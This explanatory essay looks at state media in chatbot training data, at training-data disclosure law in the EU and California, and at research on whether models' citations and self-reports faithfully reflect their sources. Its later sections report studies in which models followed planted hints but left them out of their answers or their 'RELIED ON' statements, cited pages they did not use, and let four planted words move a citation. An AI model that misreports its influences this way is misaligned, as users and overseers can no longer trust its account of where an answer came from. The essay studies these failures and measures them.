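Ceron and colleagues sampled about 1.4 million English documents from six open training datasets used for three families of open models, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the four pretraining datasets leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% in the two datasets from later training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining datasets, 6.3 to 1 in Olmo 3's example dialogues and 4.5 to 1 in its paired answers. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test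 on news articles the classifier identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones.

The strong correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between models' positions and their training text is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The positions in the four pretraining datasets are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlation doesn't establish cause.

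An audit of this kind also can't measure state media's share of the training text. The classifier might well count a sentence saying that Crimea rejoined Russia as neutral, because it is neither left nor right in the sense used here. Measuring that share requires a list of state outlets or a search for their wording, as in the studies of FineWeb and CulturaX.

### What European and Californian law requires

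The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its format. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains from which their own crawlers collected text, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

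Anyone could compare such a list with State Media Monitor's database. Large outlets such as RT and Xinhua would probably be in the top 10% if a developer had crawled them extensively. But developers don't have to say how much text came from each domain, and the Commission expressly doesn't require the "exact mix" of sources. They report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens".

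The gap is larger for ready-made public datasets. A developer who uses Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has to name and link to it but doesn't have to list the domains inside it. State-media pages obtained this way could therefore stay off the list. The mandatory sections also don't cover text that a chatbot retrieves while answering, although a footnote in the notice says that its influence on answers "may be significant".

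Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported doubts about whether the 10% rule applied to text, images and other media separately or together, and about how to measure content size.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it took effect. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

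California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data and number of data points in them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data (text or images made by AI). The law requires only a high-level summary and has no equivalent of the EU's list of domains. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

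Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law, arguing that it compels speech and threatens the company's trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal of that refusal on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force.

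Popular AI reports that California defends the summaries partly because they help people judge where a system's biases might come from, while xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals choose their data. Both arguments apply to disclosing source types, and both get stronger as the disclosure gets more detailed. A summary that says only "publicly available data" gives competitors little help, but readers can't tell from it whether the model was trained on state media.

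### What developers have published

Developers were slow to comply with the EU rule. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They graded the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document got a D and an F. Where the template calls for information about training data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure how well developers filled in the template, which has no question about state media, so even an A+ summary need not reveal how much state media a model was trained on.

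OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) to late July 2026, just before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which followed in September, shows how little a reader may learn from such a document. Under the heading for the most relevant domains, OpenAI lists only categories, including "legal and government resources", "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". News isn't among the categories. A state news agency could come under any of these three, or OpenAI might not have crawled any state news agencies. The template calls for a list of domain names, so this entry appears to fall short.

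The same summary lists Common Crawl as a source of text but does not specify how much of it OpenAI used. According to the summary, OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of those older models had learned a framing from state media, GPT-6 Astra could have learned it from that model's output, and even a complete list of crawled domains would not show this.

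The Californian disclosures are even less specific. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups its sources into public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first disclosure as similarly broad. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model theirs on these two, which would make vague disclosures the norm unless a court or regulator objects.

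### From a corpus share to a single answer

Even if a developer went further than either law requires and published state media's exact share of the training data, a reader asking about Crimea would not know how much of the relevant text came from state media.

A collection of a billion pages might include 2 million (0.2%) from state media and 100,000 that discuss who owns Crimea. Knowing the 0.2% figure, a reader still couldn't tell whether state media wrote all the Crimea pages, some of them or none. In general, if state media make up a share *p* of the collection and the relevant pages make up a share *q*, state media can supply at most *p*/*q* of the relevant pages. This limit is useful for broad subjects. If 5% of the collection is political, for example, state media can supply at most 0.2/5, or 4%, of the political pages. But when a subject is so narrow that *q* is smaller than *p*,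 as with Crimea, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

Breaking the figure down by language and subject would help. Waight and colleagues found matches with state text up to fifteen times as often among Chinese documents with certain political keywords as among Chinese documents overall. When people ask about Chinese politics in Chinese, a chatbot could show them the share for political documents, which would be far more informative than the overall share.

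Even an accurate share, calculated over the relevant pages, measures a model's exposure to a source rather than the source's effect on its answers. Developers may repeat some sources several times during training and leave others until the end, when text tends to have more influence. A published share is more useful for comparing models, or for deciding which subjects an auditor should test by retraining, than for estimating that effect. A share of zero would be the most informative result, provided the developer had also searched for copies and for synthetic text from models trained on state media.

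### Models built to be traceable

Some researchers have tried to make tracing part of the model itself. An early attempt, *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), gave every pretraining document an identifier. A second training stage used examples that paired an answer with the identifier of the document containing the information. Because making these examples for every document could be expensive, the researchers made them for only some, then tested whether the model could name the others. The method required changes to both pretraining and later training, so a developer couldn't simply add it to a finished chatbot. The model also generates the identifier as part of its output. A correct identifier shows that the model has linked a fact to a document containing it, but not that the answer would have been different without that document.

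*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture instead. In an ordinary model, many layers of calculation turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. PRISM, the paper's design, inserts a set of "prototypes" between the hidden state and the final layer. Each prototype is also a list of numbers, and training pulls it close to the hidden states of real passages, so it comes to represent a group of similar contexts.

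For each new token, PRISM measures how similar the hidden state is to every prototype and keeps the few closest. It then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of those prototypes plus a residual for whatever they don't capture. The score of each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from the prototypes and the residual, so a researcher can see how much each one added and switch it off.

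Ley and colleagues trained models with between 130 million and 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. On standard tests, the models did better than ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. Calculating influence through the prototypes was about 500 times faster than with conventional gradient-based methods using the same amount of memory. Switching off selected prototypes removed unwanted behaviour without further training or a measurable loss of quality.

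The residual is the main obstacle to basing a disclosure on the prototypes. Suppose the next word in an answer about Crimea is either "annexed" or "reunited". One prototype adds 2.4 to the score for "annexed", another adds 1.0 to the score for "reunited", and the residual adds 0.2 to "annexed" and 1.8 to "reunited". "Reunited" then scores higher, 2.8 to 2.6, although the prototypes alone favour "annexed". A user who saw only the prototypes and their associated passages would get an explanation for "annexed" instead of "reunited".

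Prototypes also group passages by context, not by publisher, so one prototype might represent both state media and independent reports on the same event. The layers that produce the hidden state are the same as in an ordinary model, and state media's influence on them is just as hard to trace. The largest PRISM model was trained on about a ninetieth as much text as Olmo 2. Ley and colleagues found that they could attach prototypes to a model after pretraining, but the clearest ones came from training the whole model with them from the start.

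## Whether cited web pages are the sources the answer used

When a chatbot searches the web and cites what it finds, anyone can see who published the cited pages. A short program can look up each link's domain in a list such as State Media Monitor's. The program could then put "Russian state-controlled media" beside every link to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

In May, NewsGuard (2026) extended its browser add-on to ChatGPT and Gemini. Subscribers, who pay $4.95 a month, see a trust score beside each source those chatbots cite. A link to TASS, Russia's state news agency, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The score measures journalistic standards, not government control, so a private hoax site could get the same score as a state broadcaster. NewsGuard also runs its own chatbot, which leaves out low-rated sites instead of labelling them. As of late 2026,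 no chatbot developer was known to have built in a state-media label, though some AI search product may have one.

Chatbots occasionally mention the type of source in the answer itself, as ChatGPT did in NPR's test when it traced petition figures to Chinese state media. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, describes another case. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Mistral Large's answers to the same question, asked eight times, ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

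Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. In the audit, 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

A label based on a cited page's domain would accurately describe the page, but it would apply to the answer only if the answer came from that page.

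### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also retrieved that document and the document helped cause the statement. A model post-rationalises when it answers from what it learned in training and then cites a document that fits.

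Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents, one stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong. A reader who opens the links can see that the nightlife document doesn't support the answer, but can't tell the other two cases apart.

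Some systems choose their citations after writing the answer, so the citations can be faithful only by luck. These systems either search for supporting documents only then, or retrieve documents before answering but choose the citations in a separate search afterwards. Other systems generate citations along with the answer. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations more likely to be faithful, but not guaranteed to be.

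Users usually can't tell how a chatbot chose its links. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports two analyses in which ChatGPT's cited sources changed when it switched between several internal search systems. The citation cards users see don't show which system supplied the sources.

### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the retrieved documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They added a few words from one of the model's answers to a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before.

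They did not measure how often the model would have cited the same document without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with this comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, a program took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to a passage the model had not cited. The model then answered the question again.

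In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia (NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID). It moved for 2.9% on a fourth set, RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. The four words caused essentially all of these changes. The model always chose the most probable next token, so removing the words restored the original citation.

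The comparison mattered more in another version of the test, where the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited the altered passage somewhere 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer already cited, so the high percentages don't show that the added words led to the citations. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for a similar version is hard to interpret for the same reason.

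Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often a planted phrase can attract a citation. It doesn't quite establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, because the original citation of the passage about Ledger may well have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that an altered passage does contain some of the answer's words, so a model told to use only the passages might cite it to follow that instruction.

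The test does show that a citation can move from one source to another while the answer stays the same. News sites often copy one another's wording. If TASS and Reuters reports share a sentence, small differences in the surrounding text might determine which report is cited, and therefore whether the user sees a state-media label.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had made from the same Qwen model by rewarding it for correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did clearly worse on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, whereas in training they had searched for themselves. Still,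 the result makes sense, because an agent would have received the full reward for a correct answer even if it cited the wrong passage.

### Changing a fact in the pages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the answer came from the retrieved passages. They found a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. They excluded answers that gave neither number.

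When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, the model correctly answered 1037, but it cited two of the altered passages, which contained the year 1866. When altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model followed them, so its citation was faithful even though its answer was absurd.

The table gives the share of claims that came from memory and how many of those claims still carried a citation.

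| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A citation therefore gave almost no indication of whether a claim came from memory or from a passage.

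The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. With a shift of 2 to 5 years instead of the usual 18 to 40, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model may use a page and still reject an impossible date in it, so the figures for small shifts are probably the best estimates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included the false date, the date from its memory and a comment that the source seemed mistaken. Abbas and colleagues counted these cases as using the passages; excluding them would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

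This test shows whether the model follows its memory or the pages when the two conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree, and then the pages may make no difference even if the model would have followed them in a conflict. When Abbas and colleagues asked the questions without any passages, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model still gave the same number for 220 of 425 claims, or 52%. By the counterfactual test, the retrieved passages did not shape those numbers. Yet for 191 of the 220, the model had switched to the false number when the passages contained one. A disclosure therefore has to make clear whether it means that a page could have changed the answer or that it did.

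### Why checking the page doesn't reveal this

Developers can automatically check whether a citation is correct by having a second model judge whether the page implies the statement citing it. A post-rationalised citation passes this check because the first model chose a page that agrees with an answer it already had. A careful human reader who opened the page would approve the citation too.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well such checks distinguish between claims made from memory and claims taken from the passages. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The main checking model averaged 0.51 across the six models they tested.

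They attribute this to the way post-rationalisation works, but their experiment can't show that. The altered passages contradicted every claim made from memory, so a good checking model should have detected the mismatched dates, and theirs mostly failed to. The argument is stronger for ordinary use, where the page and the claim agree and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

The best detectors compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the point where the disputed number appears. If the model gives the number a high probability without the passages, the claim is more likely to come from memory. These detectors averaged 0.79, but they were given the number to examine. When the detector for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model had to search the whole answer for suspicious numbers, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

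Even with the right number pointed out, at most 45% of the claims that the detector flagged came from memory. A chatbot that marked those citations as unreliable would be wrong about most of them. That might be acceptable if a false alarm is less harmful than a misleading citation. If a misleading citation is three times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile once a quarter of the flags are right.

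Abbas and colleagues explain the weak results by noting that these detectors measure which facts are stored in a model, not which source it used for an answer. A model may have a fact stored and still take it from the retrieved page. The detectors also require the model's probabilities with and without the retrieved text, which commercial chatbots don't provide to users.

### How one model decides to cite

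van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the calculations that produce a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation after the answer.

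The model relied heavily on matching names. Its early layers detected that "Uganda" in the question also occurred in the document, and later layers used this signal in deciding whether to cite. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation, as it should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations by amplifying the parts of the model that promote citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

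The researchers suggest that the model may produce the answer and the citation through separate, parallel processes. This would explain why four planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly with one short document at a time. If larger chatbots match names in the same way, the method would be unreliable for identifying political sources, since Russian, Ukrainian and independent reports on Crimea all contain the word "Crimea".

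### Removing pages and measuring the change

The counterfactual test can be applied to retrieved pages without retraining the model. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a practical method. It divides the retrieved text into sources, which can be sentences or whole documents, removes a random selection of them, and measures how probable the model's original answer still is. After repeating this with other selections, it fits a formula that scores each source by how much its presence raises the probability of the answer. In one example, 32 random selections were enough to score 98 sentences, because only a few of the sentences affected the answer.

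Random selections also help with redundant sources, which, like duplicate training documents, score zero when removed one at a time. Suppose a chatbot reads a TASS page and a Reuters page, and either is enough to produce the answer. A simplified version of ContextCite that tries all four combinations of the pages gives each a score of 0.5. If the chatbot would have given the same answer with neither page, both scores are zero. The chatbot might cite both pages in either case.

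Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. It predicted the effect of removing text better than several alternatives, including one that measured each sentence's similarity to the answer. When the researchers hid an instruction in the retrieved text and it changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

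Abbas and colleagues got a much worse result when they used ContextCite to detect claims made from memory. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. If three pages give the same date and the model also learned it in training, removing one page barely affects the answer, even if the model would have used a different date had all three pages given it. A source-type disclosure needs what ContextCite measures, so its low score on the other test is not a serious objection.

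ContextCite requires the probability of a fixed answer under each selection, so for most commercial chatbots only the developer could run it. Outsiders can sometimes run a cruder version by blocking a group of websites and comparing the answers. GDI did this with Claude and a list of 191 sites, using questions about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34.

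The sample is too small to rule out that blocking the sites had a real effect. But if it made little difference, that may be because Claude found the same claims on sites missing from the list. A label based on that list would then have disappeared from the answers even though they still repeated the narrative.

### What this means for a label on a Crimea answer

Suppose a chatbot learned in pretraining that Crimea's disputed referendum took place in March 2014. It then retrieves and cites a TASS page that gives the same date. A "state-controlled media" label on the link would be accurate, but it could lead a user to doubt a date that nobody disputes and that the chatbot didn't get from TASS.

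A missing label can also mislead users. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the text of its answers to identify its sources. An answer can also take its account of events from a state-media page while citing an encyclopedia that mentions the same names. In both cases, a program that labels links would find no state-media link to label, and a user used to seeing labels might assume that the answer didn't draw on state media.

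The hardest case to describe is when a retrieved page reinforces what the model learned in training. Suppose training on Russian state media has made a model likely to write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, and the model then retrieves a state-media page with the same wording. Removing either the page or the training text might not change the answer, because the other would still supply the word. Neither would then pass the counterfactual test, although both came from state media.

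It is unknown how often any of this happens in political answers. The tests used factual questions, mostly with answers from Wikipedia. Abbas and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion weights, and Khan and Bhuyan's models were of similar size. Command R+ was larger but dates from 2024. Today's leading chatbots may cite more carefully, or they may answer from memory more often because they have stored more facts.

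Retrieved text can affect political answers, as Li and colleagues' experiment on disputed territories showed. This effect may be much more common in some languages than in others. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, found that chatbots cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers about Latvia's election, but in only 4.0% of Latvian-language ones. Those figures count citations, so we can't tell from them how much the content of the answers differed as a result.

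A political version of the replacement test could change "annexed" to "rejoined" throughout the retrieved pages and measure how often the answer's wording changed too. This would test only one word of the answer. A link at the end of "Crimea rejoined Russia in March 2014" appears to support both the date and the verb, but the model may have taken the date from the linked page and the verb from its training.

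## Whether a model can report its own influences

A user who wants to know where a chatbot's answer about Crimea came from can ask it. The question could be about text in the model's context, such as a retrieved TASS page or the user's own remark that Crimea is Russian, or about the text the model was trained on. These need separate treatment because a model might report the first kind of influence accurately but have no means of reporting the second.

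### Hints that models leave out

Research on supplied text began with hints planted in prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts two earlier studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

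Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures of 2025 don't hold for every model. But these rates cover the model's whole reasoning, and many users read only the answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the reasoning and the answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. It mentioned the hint in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer, although it did so in its reasoning 93% of the time.

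These figures are approximate, because Young identified acknowledgments by searching for keywords. An answer containing the word "source" counted as acknowledging a hint hidden in the question's metadata, even if it didn't say that the hint mattered. Young also examined only answers that had followed a hint, so a model that credited every hint it saw, including those it did not follow, would have got a perfect score.

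### The removal test

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also penalised models for crediting information that made no difference. They gave a model a question and a tentative suggestion from the user, and told it to end with a line starting "RELIED ON:". There, the model had to name any supplied information its answer depended on, or write "none".

They then asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three repeats or had not adopted it at first. They discarded cases in which exactly two of the four repeats matched the suggested answer.

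Suppose a user suggests that Crimea's disputed referendum took place in 2014, and the chatbot agrees. It would almost certainly have said 2014 without the suggestion, so crediting the user would be a false attribution. Now suppose the user suggests 2015 and the chatbot adopts it, but it answers 2014 all four times the question is repeated without the suggestion. If the chatbot then reports that nothing influenced its answer, that would be an omission.

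The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions the model credits and the share of non-influential ones it leaves uncredited. A model that always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or decides at random scores 0.50.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows six of the eleven.

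| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models mostly erred by failing to credit suggestions that had affected their answers. GPT-5 mini credited suggestions almost regardless of whether they had affected its answers. GPT-5.5 did best, but its statements were still a poor guide to what had influenced it. Because only 270 of its roughly 3,400 answers depended on the suggestion, it credited the user wrongly more often than correctly, about 700 times compared with 150, and so was right about one time in six when it credited the user.

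Models disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response in at most 3% of the influential cases that Zhou and colleagues rechecked. In a smaller test, the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt. GPT-5 disclosed the key's influence in none of the 8 cases where the key changed its answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 92% of 40 such cases. But Gemini credited only 8% of influential user suggestions, so a good result for one kind of text is little reason to trust a model's statements about another.

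### Training a model to make the statement

Zhou and colleagues also developed CREDIT, a training method that uses the removal test to correct a model's own statements. The model answers thousands of questions with supplied information and writes a "RELIED ON" line for each. The researchers then run the removal test on each answer and replace that line with what the test found, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. Finally, they fine-tune the model on the corrected responses, which require no human labeling.

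On a test set of 105 trivia questions, CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The 1,708 questions allow a fairer comparison with the frontier models. On those, the trained models scored 0.79–0.81, still well above GPT-5.5's 0.66.

Several controls support the result. When the researchers replaced the corrected line in each training example with one from another, random example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that had changed its answer.

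A cruder rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, is harder to beat. It scored between 0.76 and 0.89, mainly because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it. On the 1,708 questions, it did slightly better than CREDIT for two of the four models. However, the rule gives users no new information, because they can compare the answer with their own suggestion themselves. What they can't work out is whether the suggestion made any difference. Among agreeing answers, the rule is no better than chance at determining this, while CREDIT scored between 0.67 and 0.82.

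The result most relevant to disclosures about state media concerns retrieved text. CREDIT's training covered user suggestions, passages, search results and answers from another AI. The researchers then tested the model on longer passages from an existing benchmark, each written to argue for a false answer to a science question. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited 98% of the passages that had influenced it, but also 65% of those that had not. Training reduced the rate of false credits to between 21% and 38%, depending on the training run, and raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

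The skill carried over unevenly to kinds of information not in the training. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts, but both gains shrank when the wording changed. For notes in the system prompt, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63. In one version, the trained model followed wrong notes almost every time but credited the influential ones in only 2% of cases. A chatbot trained this way might accurately report the influence of a TASS page but fail to mention its developer's instructions on how to discuss Crimea.

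Narrow training can make a model worse at reporting other influences. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score for reporting search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Three CREDIT models also had difficulty when a prompt contained two pieces of information that pointed to different answers, scoring between 0.75 and 0.79. The two Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where that answer had determined their own.

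Each of these questions has one short answer, so it is easy to tell whether the answer changed. An account of Crimea's annexation can change in tone or emphasis while every date stays the same, and nobody has shown that CREDIT works for changes of that kind.

A developer can also run the removal test itself, which is more accurate. Zhou and colleagues report that a single extra answer without the suggestion reproduces their four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this is slightly optimistic because the extra answer was one of the four. Reruns require more computation, however. Testing ten retrieved pages one at a time takes ten reruns, and testing every combination would take 1,024. CREDIT's statement comes with the answer and requires almost no extra computation, so a developer could show it routinely and use reruns to audit a sample.

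### Why the reasoning doesn't reach the answer

Other researchers had trained models to acknowledge influences in their reasoning, so that someone monitoring the model could spot them. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the same questions and removal test. Whenever the user's suggestion was shaping the answer, they inserted a sentence into the reasoning that said so. Qwen3-8B learned this fairly well, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning, but its final "RELIED ON" line stayed at 0.50, which is chance.

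One possible cause was that the training examples still had their original final lines, most of which read "none" even when the suggestion was influential. The researchers therefore repeated the training without training the model on that line. The model still acknowledged 77% of the 52 influential suggestions in its reasoning but credited none of them in its final line.

The most likely explanation is that a model learns the statement in its reasoning and the one it shows the user as separate habits. Nothing in the training rewards the model for making them match. For example, when asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, a CREDIT-trained Qwen3-8B correctly answered Leon Trotsky without help. When a hidden tag gave Fidel Castro as the verified answer, it answered Castro. Its reasoning ended with a draft statement that it had relied on the tag, but it wrote "none" in the line shown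 to the user.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between detecting an influence and stating it. The researchers inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" before "stayed late at the office", and checked whether the model's decision changed. Fine-tuning taught two small models to predict whether the word had mattered, raising the correlation between their predictions and the word's actual effect from near zero to over 0.66. But the models' explanations still tended to leave the word out. The explanations reached a similar correlation only after the researchers rewarded them for mentioning the word when it had changed the decision and omitting it when it had not.

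Young suggests that ordinary training may create the gap. If a developer rewards only correct final answers, a model may learn to keep a suspicious-looking hint out of the answer while still using it in the reasoning. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results of both training experiments, in which explanations improved when training targeted them directly.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

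A model may write a correct "RELIED ON" line without observing its own workings, because it has learned which questions it tends to find hard and therefore when a suggestion is likely to sway it. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, the classifier predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87. The statement added information, but much of the influence was predictable without it, and the researchers do not claim that their models introspect.

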